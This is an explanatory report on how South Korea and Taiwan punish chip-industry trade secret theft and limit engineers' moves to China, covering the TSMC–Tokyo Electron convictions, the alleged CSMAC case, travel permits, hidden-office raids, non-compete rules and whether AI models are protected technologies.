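Park Kyun-taek, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Party, has proposed a separate statute with heavier penalties for industrial spies. Kang Ki-joong, a lawyer who heads an industrial security association, told the newspaper Segye Ilbo in September 2026 that people should hesitate to leak technology because it would make them spies. He wanted them to fear that their descendants would inherit the label, like the descendants of Koreans who collaborated with Japanese rule. The public seems to agree at least on the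 penalties, as one July estimate put support for tougher punishment at 90 percent.

The best argument for this side is that long prison terms at least make selling secrets less attractive. An engineer who can earn several times a Samsung salary for years may accept the risk of a suspended sentence, and the employer that pays for the secret usually escapes punishment. Lee Myung-soo, who heads the law firm Yoon & Yang, told Segye Ilbo that he also supports the bill because it would give victim companies a larger role in trials. That would help when the defence understands the technology better than the prosecutor does. He would vary the penalties by type of spy rather than type of technology, which is odd given that South Korea's main protection law depends on a list of technologies.

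Opponents of ever longer sentences doubt that they deter much. Criminologists, among them Daniel Nagin in a 2013 review of the research, have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the punishment. If one leaker in ten is caught and serves five years, the average leaker can expect six months in prison. Doubling either the sentence or the share of leakers caught raises this to a year. But people tend to discount a punishment that may come many years later, as Kim's did. Unlike longer sentences, catching more leakers can also limit the damage, because investigators sometimes intervene before a competitor has used the files.

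South Korea is hiring more investigators as well as considering heavier penalties. But in October 2026, while legislators were discussing those penalties, a reorganisation took away prosecutors' power to investigate leaks, which might let some leakers go uncaught. If the main shortage is of experienced investigators, that change could easily weaken deterrence more than a new statute would strengthen it.

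The other objection is that wider offences catch people who are only changing jobs. The law firm Shin & Kim gave this warning about the January 2023 amendment, and it has become more justified since. An engineer who knows that technology will be used abroad can now face the heavier penalties even without wanting that to happen, and an unmarked document on the company network can be a trade secret. Someone who moves to a foreign employer with a few old reports on a laptop therefore faces more legal risk than in 2022.

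Prosecutors would answer that the engineer can avoid all this by leaving the reports behind. That is a fair answer for files, and the SK hynix employee, who photographed documents for a résumé, is hard to defend. It helps less with knowledge that engineers carry in their heads, because the boundary between a protected secret and ordinary experience is as uncertain as it was before the reforms.

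## Taiwan's first prosecutions over TSMC secrets, 2025–2026

Taiwan convicted the first people under its amended National Security Act on 27 April 2026, less than ten months after TSMC reported the theft of its secrets. The secrets had gone to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. Prosecutors filed an indictment in a second case in July 2026, alleging a plan to take TSMC documents to China. That case apparently had no verdict by early December.

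### How the secrets reached a supplier

Chen Li-ming was a yield engineer at TSMC's Fab 12, where his job was to raise the share of working chips on each wafer. He then joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit. TSMC was Tokyo Electron's most important customer, and Chen wanted to win his new employer more orders for etching machines to be used in TSMC's 2-nanometre process, the most advanced at the time.

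A chip maker tests competing machines on each production step before buying the best one in large numbers. A supplier that knows what the step requires, and where its own machine falls short, can fix the machine before the next test. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, Chen repeatedly asked former colleagues for such confidential information, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). Two of them, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, gave him access to documents, which he photographed.

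*TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026) reports that TSMC's internal monitoring detected "abnormal access" to confidential files by the engineers. A photograph of a screen doesn't appear in a download log, but the system can still record who opened the file. The monitoring was not especially quick, because Chen had been asking for secrets for at least 18 months when TSMC filed its complaint on 8 July 2025.

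### From complaint to final judgment

Investigators carried out searches and interviews from 25 to 28 July, and a court ordered Chen, Wu and Ko detained. Prosecutors indicted the three on 27 August, 50 days after the complaint. They did not charge three other people arrested at the start, the Taipei Times reported. On 2 December they added Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit as a defendant.

More TSMC secrets then turned up in the unit's cloud storage. Lu Yi-yin, who worked there, had deleted images of TSMC documents after learning that TSMC had found Chen out, but the files later reappeared for unknown reasons. Lu told the company, which told investigators, according to *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (謝, 2026). When prosecutors showed Chen the evidence, he confessed and named another source inside TSMC, an engineer called Chen Wei-chieh. Prosecutors filed a second set of charges on 5 January 2026.

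News reports disagree about what Chen Wei-chieh supplied. Hsieh and Wu (2026), in *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft*, call it 14-nanometre technology, which would make it more than ten years old. Bruyas reports that the court described it as 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) technology, which would make it more advanced than the 2-nanometre process. Bruyas is probably right, because TSMC called its process of the older generation 16-nanometre. The confusion could easily have come from the relevant entry on Taiwan's list, which covers manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below.

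The defendants tried to conceal evidence. Chen Li-ming deleted chat messages, and Chen Wei-chieh replaced his phone and work computer soon after hearing about the investigation, according to the court's detention order of 27 March 2026. But prosecutors had other chat records, the photographed documents, and TSMC's account and monitoring logs. The logs provided evidence against Chen Wei-chieh, but TSMC apparently did not notice his copying until the files turned up at Tokyo Electron.

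Prosecutors also had a letter from the Ministry of Economic Affairs about the listed technology. In 2023, the prosecutor Liu Yi-chun had criticised the requirement to prove both a trade secret and a listed technology. That requirement did not prevent convictions here, but this was an easy first test because the victim cooperated fully, the secrets were plainly valuable, and most of the defendants confessed.

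The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court finished hearing the case on 26 March and gave its verdict a month later. On 30 July 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh. Prosecutors, Wu, Ko and the company had not appealed.

| Defendant | Convicted of | Sentence sought | Sentence given | Status on 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming, formerly of TSMC, then Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Five offences, including theft for use abroad | 14 years, plus 7 in the second indictment | 10 years | Final |
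| Wu Ping-chun, TSMC | Theft for use abroad (Trade Secrets Act) and extraterritorial use (National Security Act) | 9 years | 3 years | Final |
| Ko Yi-ping, TSMC | Extraterritorial use | 7 years | 2 years | Final |
| Chen Wei-chieh, TSMC | Extraterritorial use | 8 years 8 months | 6 years | Final |
| Lu Yi-yin, Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Destroying evidence | 1 year | 10 months, suspended for three years | Appeal pending |
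| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Failing to prevent the thefts | NT$120 million, plus NT$25 million in the second indictment | NT$150 million, suspended for three years | Final |

Lu's suspension also required her to pay NT$1 million to the treasury and attend six classes on the law.

### The court's reasons

Chen Li-ming received the longest term because he had committed five offences. He photographed confidential files four times and once received files from Chen Wei-chieh. Judge Chang Ming-huang said that Chen Li-ming's main motive was to "improve his personal work performance" (Lai and Chan, 2026, *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years in TSMC*). But the court held that he had put the industry's competitiveness and Taiwan's economic security at risk. It gave him some credit for identifying Chen Wei-chieh.

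Confession made a large difference to the others' sentences. Wu and Ko confessed during the investigation and at trial, and TSMC forgave them in writing. Ko's two-year sentence is below the normal three-year minimum for extraterritorial use, presumably because the act lets courts reduce the penalty for people who confess throughout. Chen Wei-chieh got three times as long as Ko for the same offence. He admitted copying the files and sending them to Chen Li-ming, but denied that this broke the National Security Act. TSMC had not forgiven him, and the court considered the 14-angstrom material particularly sensitive.

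It is odd that a company's forgiveness should count for so much in a national security case. If a theft harms the whole country, TSMC is hardly in a position to forgive it on the country's behalf. The practice does give an engineer who wants forgiveness a reason to tell the company exactly what was taken, but it also puts pressure on defendants with an arguable defence not to raise it. Chen Wei-chieh gave the files to someone who worked for a company's office in Taiwan, so he could reasonably have disputed that he intended them for use abroad. If that was his defence, it may have added several years to his prison sentence.

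The new law probably wasn't necessary for sentences of this length. The Trade Secrets Act's ten-year maximum already allowed them, and the court applied that act to some of Chen Li-ming's and Wu's offences. Some of those offences may have come before the new law took effect or involved technology not on the list.

The amendment had a clearer effect on the speed of the case. Such cases skip a level of court, so the defendants had only one appeal, which the Supreme Court decided about three months after the verdict.

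### The fine on Tokyo Electron Taiwan

This was also the first conviction of a company under the amended act. Prosecutors charged Tokyo Electron Taiwan because it had not supervised Chen Li-ming adequately or taken sufficient steps to prevent violations of the law, and the court agreed. Prosecutors did not accuse the company of ordering the thefts.

The fine of NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million) was slightly more than the combined total of the two fines prosecutors had requested. Since one act of extraterritorial use normally carries a fine of at most NT$50 million, the total must cover several offences. The court suspended the fine for three years, provided that the company pays NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury within one year. These payments equal the fine, so the suspension saves the company no money. Its main practical effect is that two-thirds of the money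 goes to TSMC instead of the state.

Tokyo Electron had hired an engineer from TSMC, its biggest customer, and given him a job that involved winning business from TSMC. Such hiring is common and legal, but it raises fairly obvious questions about where the engineer gets his information. Anyone at Tokyo Electron who used photographs of TSMC's internal documents to assess an etching machine could presumably have guessed that TSMC had not agreed to share them.

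TIPLO (2026) describes another Taiwanese trade secret ruling, about an employee who used someone else's secrets in an internal presentation. The court held that the employer had not done its utmost to prevent the offence because it had not taken the necessary measures. Under the two rulings, a company commits an offence if it does too little to prevent such conduct, but neither ruling specifies how much is enough. Tokyo Electron was still convicted, but it received some leniency for its later improvements, its cooperation, and a settlement with TSMC that its Japanese parent joined.

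Tokyo Electron dismissed Chen in August 2025 and said it had found no evidence that anyone had shared the secrets with third parties. After the verdict it said that neither the parent nor the Taiwanese unit had been involved as an organisation, and promised tighter control of information. Its denial is compatible with the conviction, because a company can fail to prevent a theft it knew nothing about. The statement about third parties did not address the presence of the secrets inside Tokyo Electron. TSMC told the court that they had not gone beyond the Taiwanese unit and its parent in Japan.

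*TSMC secrets leak puts Japan's Tokyo Electron on hot seat* (Mochizuki and Wu, 2025) reported that when the case became public, people in the chip industry could see no clear reason for Tokyo Electron to steal from TSMC. Tokyo Electron's customers already shared their technology plans for the next ten years with it, and it would lose much more from a break with TSMC than it could gain from a few documents. The judge's finding on motive makes the case less puzzling, because an employee who wants to look good at work can take a risk that makes no sense for the employer.

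Tokyo Electron's commercial relationship with TSMC probably put more pressure on it than the fine did. TSMC spends more on chipmaking equipment than any other company, and Tokyo Electron's managers flew to Taiwan within days of the arrests. A Chinese chip maker that sells nothing to TSMC would have had much less reason to cooperate.

### Why the first convictions did not involve China

In 2022, supporters of the amendment were mainly worried about Chinese companies and the engineers they recruited. The first people convicted under it, in 2026, had helped a Japanese supplier that TSMC had honoured in 2024 for technical collaboration and production support.

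The offence of extraterritorial use made this possible, because it requires no link to a foreign state and Tokyo Electron is a private company. Prosecutors still had to prove that the defendants intended the secrets for use outside Taiwan. This was not entirely straightforward, because Chen wanted to sell machines for TSMC's own factories. The use abroad was presumably the work done in Japan to improve those machines.

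One could object that this was a supplier's attempt to win orders, which ordinary trade secret law could have handled, and that calling it a threat to national security exaggerates the harm. TSMC itself told the court that Tokyo Electron is not a competitor. Rival equipment makers such as Lam Research and Applied Materials may have had the most to complain about, since they would have been bidding against a company with an unfair advantage.

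Prosecutors nevertheless had good reason to take the leak seriously. An equipment maker works for many chip makers, so knowledge from one customer can improve the machines it sells to the others. About 40 percent of Tokyo Electron's sales came from China in 2025, although American export controls kept it from selling some of its most advanced machines there. There is no evidence that TSMC's secrets reached a Chinese customer. If the new law had required a link to a foreign state, prosecutors could have used it only after the secrets had spread much further, if at all.

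The Tokyo Electron convictions are weak evidence that the law can stop Chinese recruitment. The defendants lived in Taiwan, where the police could arrest them, and the company had a business there to protect.

### The planned company in China

On 20 July 2026 prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager, also surnamed Chen, and asked for a seven-year prison sentence. They called it the first case under the act involving an attempt to take Taiwan's most sensitive chip technology to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*.

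The alleged recruiter was Ding Xiaohu, a Chinese citizen with a Hong Kong passport. Prosecutors say he took instructions from the Nanning station of the Political Work Department of China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Techsoda's *Ex-TSMC Manager Indicted for Stealing 21 Trade Secrets for China* reports that from 2018 he visited Taiwan under the pretext of tourism, business or religious exchanges about the sea goddess Mazu, and that he spent more than NT$10 million on a spy network there. He allegedly recruited the deputy manager through an intermediary surnamed Huang.

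Between May 2023 and February 2024, the two allegedly planned a company in China called CSMAC, which would analyse semiconductor materials. The deputy manager drafted a "Blue Ocean" plan for recruiting Taiwanese chip engineers to work there. Prosecutors say he also copied 21 TSMC documents without permission and took them home, to show potential investors and advisers how much he knew. Some covered listed technologies and others contained ordinary trade secrets.

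*Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (Hsieh and Kao, 2026) reports that TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated and recovered all the copies before anyone transferred the technology. Prosecutors found the case separately, when evidence from another spying investigation pointed to the deputy manager. *Seven charged with espionage* (Wu and Khan, 2025) reports that in November 2025 they had charged Ding and six current and former members of Taiwan's military with spying in that earlier case. On 28 May 2026 investigators searched five places, and the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court ordered the deputy manager's detention.

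This case may be harder to prove than the Tokyo Electron case. Ding, who could have explained the arrangement best, died of an illness while in detention before his own trial ended. The date of the copying will also matter, because more than half of the period covered by the indictment came before the new offences took effect in December 2023.

News reports say the deputy manager is accused of copying documents that he intended to use in China, which sounds like extraterritorial use rather than economic espionage. If that is the charge, prosecutors have avoided the difficulty of proving that he acted for the Chinese state. The first case about China would then use the same offence that convicted people who helped a Japanese supplier, and no chip case would yet have been charged as economic espionage, the amendment's most serious crime.

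### Detection, speed and harm

| | Tokyo Electron | CSMAC |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the acts | Second half of 2023 to first half of 2025 | May 2023 to February 2024, as alleged |
| How the authorities learned of them | TSMC's complaint | Evidence from a spy case |
| First searches | 25 July 2025 | 28 May 2026 |
| First indictment | 27 August 2025 | 20 July 2026 |
| First verdict | 27 April 2026 | Apparently none by early December 2026 |
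| Where the secrets went | Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit and Japanese parent | The deputy manager's home, according to prosecutors |

TSMC's monitoring detected both thefts, and a complaint from TSMC started the Tokyo Electron investigation. No report mentions a complaint about the deputy manager, so the company may have recovered its documents and treated the matter as closed. That would be understandable, since publicity would not have helped TSMC, but it would also have left Ding free to try someone else. At least 27 months passed between the end of the alleged plan and the searches.

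Both cases moved quickly once investigators had carried out searches. Prosecutors had a strong reason to hurry, because a Taiwanese court can detain a suspect for only two months during an investigation, with one extension of two more. They filed charges within the first two months in both cases. At trial, if the maximum penalty is ten years or less, the court can extend a defendant's initial three months of detention only three times, by two months each. Chen Li-ming's third extension began on 1 April 2026, so if that limit applied to him, the court had until the end of May to reach a verdict or release him.

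The fast prosecution was hard on the defendants. Chen Li-ming spent almost eight months in detention between his first indictment and the verdict, and the court barred even his wife and parents from visiting or writing to him until January 2026. The court cited the risk that defendants would coordinate their stories or destroy evidence, which was plausible given the deleted messages and the discarded laptop.

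The trial was fast, but by the time of the complaint some of TSMC's secrets had probably been at Tokyo Electron for more than a year. The damage seems to have stayed small mainly because Tokyo Electron was a supplier with strong reasons to repair its relationship with TSMC. CXMT, the recipient in the Korean case, was a new competitor. A similar delay would have given it a useful start, though far less than the six years it had before investigators stepped in.

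If the prosecutors' account is right, TSMC prevented more harm in the CSMAC case, and did so long before anyone was arrested. Recovering the copies may not have fully protected the secrets, because someone who has studied documents at home can remember part of them. The threat of prosecution may have helped persuade the deputy manager to return the copies, but the indictment came too late to affect the outcome.

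The Blue Ocean plan might have done more damage than the 21 files, because a few dozen experienced engineers could have brought CSMAC knowledge that the files could not contain. The act's trade secret offences do not stop engineers from taking jobs in China.

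## Limits on engineers' jobs and travel, and what they cost

Engineers in Taiwan may generally take jobs with chip makers in China. Taiwan's law on relations with mainland China (the cross-strait act) makes this harder by requiring some researchers to get permission before they visit China and by punishing Chinese companies that hire through unapproved offices in Taiwan. South Korea has no similar travel rule and relies mainly on contracts between engineers and their employers. All of these limits apply before anyone has taken a secret, so they also affect people who would never take one.

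### Who needs permission to visit China

The travel rule took effect on 28 April 2023 (Chung and Chin, 2023). Article 9 of the cross-strait act already required ministers, mayors and officials who do secret work to get permission to travel, and the amendment extended this requirement to people working on government-supported projects in core key technologies. A panel from the interior and justice ministries, the National Security Bureau, the Mainland Affairs Council and other agencies decides each application.

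The implementing rules require permission only when the project's results are on the list of core key technologies and more than half of its budget comes from the government. Suppose a university and a chip company share a NT$100 million project on a listed packaging method. The researchers who know its secrets would need permission if the government paid NT$51 million, but not if it paid NT$49 million.

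The drafters said the constitution protects freedom of movement, so they had to choose the least intrusive limit that would work. They also wanted a threshold that researchers could understand in advance and courts could review, and they took the one-half figure from other Taiwanese laws, including the one on state-owned companies. This is a sensible way to write a rule that will survive in court, but the government's share of the budget has little to do with the harm a leak would cause. TSMC pays for most of its own research, so the rule probably misses most of the engineers Chinese chip makers would most like to hire. The Economic Democracy Union, a campaign group, objected in October 2021 that the proposed rule covered too few people to stop much theft, the Taipei Times reported.

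Once a project qualifies, its managers list the project leader and everyone else with access to the technical secrets. The funding agency sends the list to the immigration agency and notifies the people on it. The register records each person's technology, any foreign nationality, and the dates control begins and ends. Control lasts three years after the person leaves or the funding stops. Government bodies can extend this period for their former officials, but Article 9 does not let anyone extend it for researchers.

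### How the permits work

Researchers who are still on a project can ask to travel to China to visit a spouse or relatives as distant as cousins, deal with a family illness or death, or attend a meeting connected with their work. They may not go there to study. The official procedure requires them to apply at least seven working days ahead with an itinerary and supporting documents, although the authorities can waive the deadline in an emergency. Changing planes in Shanghai also requires permission, even if the traveller never leaves the airport.

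The researcher must file a report within seven working days after the trip and must mention any threats or inducements that might have led to a breach of the law. This may be the most useful part of the procedure, because it gives an honest researcher a routine way to tell the authorities about a recruiter.

Travelling without permission carries a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (up to about US$325,000, according to Taiwan News), but no prison term. The fine for failing to file the report is NT$20,000 to NT$100,000. A senior civil servant who needs permission only because of rank faces that same smaller fine for an unapproved trip, so a researcher's fine for the same trip can be 100 times as large.

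The known violations involve civil servants. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, found that 55 senior civil servants had travelled to China without permission between January 2013 and February 2024, and that another 263 of lower rank had broken the travel rules for their rank by the end of 2023. It censured the cabinet for doing too little about known gaps in the system. Enforcing the rule against researchers will probably be no easier, particularly after they leave their jobs. The immigration agency can notice when someone on its register boards a flight to Shanghai, but it may miss someone who flies to Tokyo first.

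### Hiring through hidden offices

The cross-strait act requires Chinese companies to get approval before they do business in Taiwan. Recruiting engineers is not itself a crime under the act, but a company that rents an office and hires them without approval breaks the law, even if they bring no secrets. On 18 November 2022 the maximum penalty rose from one year in prison and a fine of NT$150,000 to three years and NT$15 million (Chung and Liu, 2022, *Law to combat espionage takes effect*).

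The same amendment extended the requirement to companies based elsewhere that have Chinese investors. Under the economy ministry's rules, a company counts as Chinese-funded if Chinese businesses provide more than 30 percent of its funding or hold more than 30 percent of its shares. Even an approved office may not do research and development. Taiwan also bans all Chinese investment in chip design, so a Chinese design company has no legal way to employ Taiwanese designers on the island.

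One company's departure helped prompt these changes. Hestia Power, a Taiwanese designer of silicon carbide chips, disbanded unexpectedly in February 2021, and key staff and technology moved to a company of the same name in Shanghai. The government's Industrial Technology Research Institute had been an investor in Hestia Power, DIGITIMES reported. In September 2024 the Investigation Bureau accused eight companies of operating illegally in Taiwan, including the Shanghai company and Emotibot, a Chinese AI company. The bureau said the Shanghai company had brought in capital through foreign shell companies, partly with money from a Chinese state chip fund, according to the Taipei Times.

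The bureau has since announced a round of searches every spring and summer.

| Announced | Companies | Places searched | People questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 11 | 34 | 90 |
| August 2025 | 16 | 70 | 120 |
| March 2026 | 11 | 49 | 90 |
| August 2026 | 17 | 64 | 114 |

The March 2025 round included SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, Blanchard reports in *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*. In August 2025 the bureau named more companies, including Goertek, a major Apple supplier. It had filed no charges when it announced that round. An investigator told the Taipei Times that the bureau handled about 25 to 30 such cases a year.

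One of the 16 cases from August 2025 led to an indictment on 11 May 2026. Prosecutors charged the East Asia sales director of Novosense Microelectronics, a Chinese chip designer, with running its business in Taiwan without approval. They say he rented an office in Taipei and hired four former employees of the American chip maker Texas Instruments. Novosense allegedly paid the staff in US dollars through personnel firms in Singapore and Hong Kong, and left them out of Taiwan's standard employee insurance so that the authorities would not notice them.

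The four did sales and customer service, according to Focus Taiwan's *China IC firm employee indicted over illegal operations in Taiwan* (2026), which mentions no stolen secret. The bureau presents its raids as a defence of Taiwan's chip expertise, but the case shows that the offence is broad enough to also cover a foreign company that wants to sell its products through experienced local staff.

### Many convictions, light sentences

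These cases are much more common than theft cases. In 2022 the security services solved 31 cases of unapproved business and hiring, and seven thefts of trade secrets for China, according to a Control Yuan summary. In 2023 the justice ministry counted 28 hiring cases and three thefts. Over six years, the bureau closed 166 investigations of technology companies suspected of hiding Chinese ties and 67 investigations of trade secret theft linked to China, according to government figures published in Rest of World's *Taiwan's six-year hunt for China's undercover chip labs* (2026).

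Reporters found court records for 36 of the 166 cases, and all 36 ended in convictions. TechRadar's *Taiwan is cracking down on tech companies hiding their illegal Chinese ownership* treats 36 as the total number of convictions. Gear Live (2026) points out that 36 is a minimum, because Taiwanese cases enter the public record only after a judgment. In 33 of the 36, the company was doing research or designing chips, so the Novosense case is not typical.

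The high conviction rate contrasts with prosecutors' trouble in trade secret trials. In these cases, they need to prove only that a business was Chinese-controlled and had no approval, which they can do with payroll records, chat messages and company websites. Unlike in trade secret trials, they don't have to explain a manufacturing process to a judge or show that the employer guarded it well.

The sentences have been light, however. In April 2025 a court in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, fined a company NT$500,000 (about US$15,000) and gave its head a suspended six-month term (臺灣新竹地方法院, *114年度易字第143號*). A year later a New Taipei court gave two defendants who had confessed suspended terms of five and six months, and ordered them to pay NT$280,000 and NT$300,000 (臺灣新北地方法院, *115年度審簡字第68號*). The four defendants described in Tsai and Chung's *Four convicted over tech-talent poaching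 for China* had to pay the state NT$450,000.

The High Court was stricter in February 2026, when it overturned a lower court's judgment on prosecutors' appeal and sentenced a man to eight months in prison for helping a Beijing company design chips in Taiwan. According to 臺灣高等法院's *114年度上易字第899號*, the company's head, who is still wanted by the authorities, had used a Cayman Islands firm in 2015 to buy a Taiwanese manufacturer's whole set-top box division for NT$330 million. A fine of NT$500,000 would matter little to a buyer that can spend that much on a team of engineers, although losing the office and its staff might hurt.

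The number of cases has barely changed since the penalties rose. The rounds in the table total 27 companies in 2025 and 28 in 2026, and the six-year average is also about 28 a year (166 cases). The steady number probably reflects how many cases the bureau can handle. The Taipei Times reported that the bureau was already looking into about 100 Chinese companies in April 2022, so it did not lack potential cases. The figures therefore can't show whether the heavier penalties have discouraged Chinese companies from opening hidden offices.

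### Jobs that Taiwanese people may not take

The cross-strait act bans Taiwanese citizens outright from holding posts in Chinese party, military or government bodies, and the government applies this ban to institutions that those bodies run. 臺北高等行政法院's *111年度訴字第1552號* concerned a man who had headed a Taiwanese centre of a research institute founded by Tsinghua University and the city of Xiamen. The education ministry penalised him, and the court rejected his challenge.

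Research grants can also lead to penalties. The education ministry fined a professor NT$300,000 in February 2021 for leading three Chinese state research projects without permission between 2009 and 2019. In a report on the case, the Control Yuan noted that the fine was out of proportion to what he earned, and that the ministry had penalised nobody else after months of investigation. The ministry learned of the projects from a complaint. If a university can miss ten years of outside research by its own professor, the state is unlikely to know much about what engineers in private companies do.

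### What South Korean companies can ask of their staff

South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act leaves these limits to the employer. It requires a holder of national core technology to manage its specialists' job changes, but as of January 2023 the act did not specify how long a company could keep someone from joining a competitor. Under Article 3, in CSET's translation, companies and universities must also try to protect researchers from unfair treatment, and not to obstruct the spread of knowledge. The article uses the word "endeavor", so a researcher would have difficulty enforcing it.

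A separate South Korean statute on strategic industries, in force since August 2022, is more specific. A company with a designated strategic technology can have its key specialists designated too, and sign contracts with them that bar them from joining foreign companies in the same industry for a set period. The contracts can also require them to report their next job. If the company seriously fears a leak abroad, it can ask the industry ministry for a specialist's travel records. Taiwan instead requires researchers to ask the government before they travel.

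Some measures are meant to encourage engineers to stay. In 2023 South Korea's patent office hired 30 experienced chip engineers as examiners, partly to give people near the end of their careers an alternative to working for a Chinese company. Samsung has a "senior track" that lets selected staff work past the usual retirement age of 60. These programmes address a weakness, since an engineer who loses a management post at 53 may have ten good working years left and no domestic employer willing to hire them. But the industry has tens of thousands of engineers, and the patent office hired only 30.

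### When a court forbids a job

An engineer who has signed a promise not to compete can still join a competitor, and the old employer then has to ask a court to intervene. The South Korean constitution protects the freedom to choose an occupation, and in 2010 the Supreme Court held that such a promise is void if it restricts that freedom too much. Judges consider whether the employer has an interest worth protecting, the employee's position, and how long and how widely the ban applies. They also consider what the employee received in return, why they left, and whether the ban serves the public interest.

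SK hynix used such a promise against a designer of high-bandwidth memory who left in July 2022, agreed not to join a competitor for two years, and then became an executive at the American memory maker Micron. SK hynix went to court in August 2023. On 29 February 2024 the Seoul Central District Court barred the designer from working for Micron until 26 July 2024, with a penalty of 10 million won for each day of a breach. The court thought the designer's help could save Micron much of the time it needed to catch up. The order covered less than five of the 24 months the designer had agreed to.

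A Taiwanese court took even longer to act against Liang Mong-song, the former TSMC research director who joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued him that year, after his non-compete agreement had expired, and argued that he would inevitably use its secrets. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld an order that kept him from working for Samsung until the end of the year. He had already been there for four years, and such a ban protects secrets only if it takes effect before the engineer starts the new job. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC.

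Taiwan has limited non-compete agreements more strictly than South Korea since December 2015. They may last at most two years, and the employer must pay the former employee at least half of the old salary while the ban lasts. Companies therefore have to consider which former employees are worth paying to stay away from competitors. In South Korea, payment is only one factor that judges weigh, so a company may be able to enforce a ban even if it paid the former employee very little.

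### Do the limits keep engineers at home?

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of these limits well. The best-known figure for Taiwan is a 2019 estimate by the magazine Business Weekly that more than 3,000 chip engineers had left for China, nearly a tenth of those in chip research and development. That estimate predates the travel rule and the heavier penalties. A later count would help, but the pandemic and American export controls also affected later moves to China, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of Taiwan's rules.

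The effect is probably modest, because Chinese companies offer Taiwanese engineers five to ten times the average salary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership*. An engineer who earns NT$2 million a year and moves to China for five times as much would earn an extra NT$8 million a year. Within 15 months, the raise would cover even the maximum fine for unapproved travel. Yang Chung-hsin, the civil servant who criticised the 2022 amendments in the Taipei Times, also doubted that they would keep the most senior people from leaving.

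Research on the effects of such limits comes mostly from the United States, where states differ in whether they enforce noncompete agreements. Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) used patent records to compare inventors there with inventors in states that did not enforce them, before and after the change. Job moves in Michigan fell by about 8 percent relative to the other states. Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh later found that the change also led more inventors to leave Michigan for states without enforcement, especially inventors with the most-cited patents.

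Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei (2023) compared patents in states that made these promises easier or harder to enforce with patents in states that made no change. A typical move towards stricter enforcement led to 16 to 19 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations, over the next ten years. In theory, stricter enforcement could also have encouraged innovation, because a company has more reason to invest in research if its engineers can't take the results to a competitor. The study suggests that any such benefit was smaller than the loss from slower movement of people and ideas.

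These results apply only partly to Taiwan and South Korea. The American rules restricted moves between domestic companies, while Taiwan's travel rule lets an engineer move from TSMC to another Taiwanese company and use general experience there. A limit that applies only to foreign employers should therefore harm domestic innovation less. The SK hynix designer, however, had promised not to join any competitor, and that kind of agreement is closer to what the American studies measured.

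### Security and suspicion

The Investigation Bureau argues for intervening early because hiring can take away an advantage even if no files are copied. In August 2026 it said that Chinese recruitment of "core high-tech talent" could erode Taiwan's advantages in AI research, according to Reuters' *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high tech talent* (2026). Companies have good reason to agree, because a team that moves together can rebuild much of a process from experience, as several of the CXMT defendants say they did. By the time a court can establish whether the team also used stolen notes, the factory may be running.

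The bureau has also aimed its raids fairly narrowly, at companies that allegedly hid who owned them. Wen-Yee Lee, who covered the March 2026 raids for Reuters, describes foreign-funded shell companies and unauthorised offices. An engineer who answers an advertisement from a supposedly Singaporean company that is actually Chinese cannot make an informed choice about working for it. Punishing that deception restricts engineers less than banning them from working for Chinese companies would.

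Rules aimed at one country can easily turn into suspicion of people with ties to that country. A Taiwanese researcher with a wife from Shanghai has to ask a security panel for permission to visit her parents, while a colleague with a wife from Osaka does not. The American experience suggests that such suspicion can backfire. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that led to several failed prosecutions of scientists of Chinese origin. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 such scientists at American universities and found that 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer, and thinking about leaving is not the same as leaving. But the researchers also tracked changes of address in published papers and found that a growing number of scientists had moved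 from the United States to China.

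## Whether the two laws cover AI, and the first AI secrets cases

Taiwan's list of core technologies has included the design of chips for AI computing since 31 December 2024. Neither Taiwan nor South Korea is known to have listed an AI model or a method of training one, although AI is among the fields in the draft that Taiwan published in November 2026. The best-documented prosecution over AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in the United States, which keeps no such list. He was sentenced in September 2026 to just under a year in prison.

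### AI on the two lists

South Korea had 76 national core technologies in 13 fields after a revision on 5 July 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *New Designation of 'National Core Technologies' Including Hydrogen Power Generation*. The fields ranged from semiconductors and robots to steel and shipbuilding, but did not include AI. The four technologies added that day were for nuclear power, gas turbines and high-speed trains. The industry ministry can revise the list whenever it sees a need, so AI could be on it by December 2026.

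The South Korean list protects some of the hardware that AI depends on, because its DRAM entry also covers the chips in high-bandwidth memory. It is less clear whether any entry covers the design of an AI processor.

Taiwan's list covers the design and manufacture of advanced AI processors. The final wording of the November 2026 draft will determine whether its AI part protects models or only the equipment that runs them. Until the cabinet announces the final version, someone who steals a model's weights in Taiwan can probably be prosecuted only under the Trade Secrets Act.

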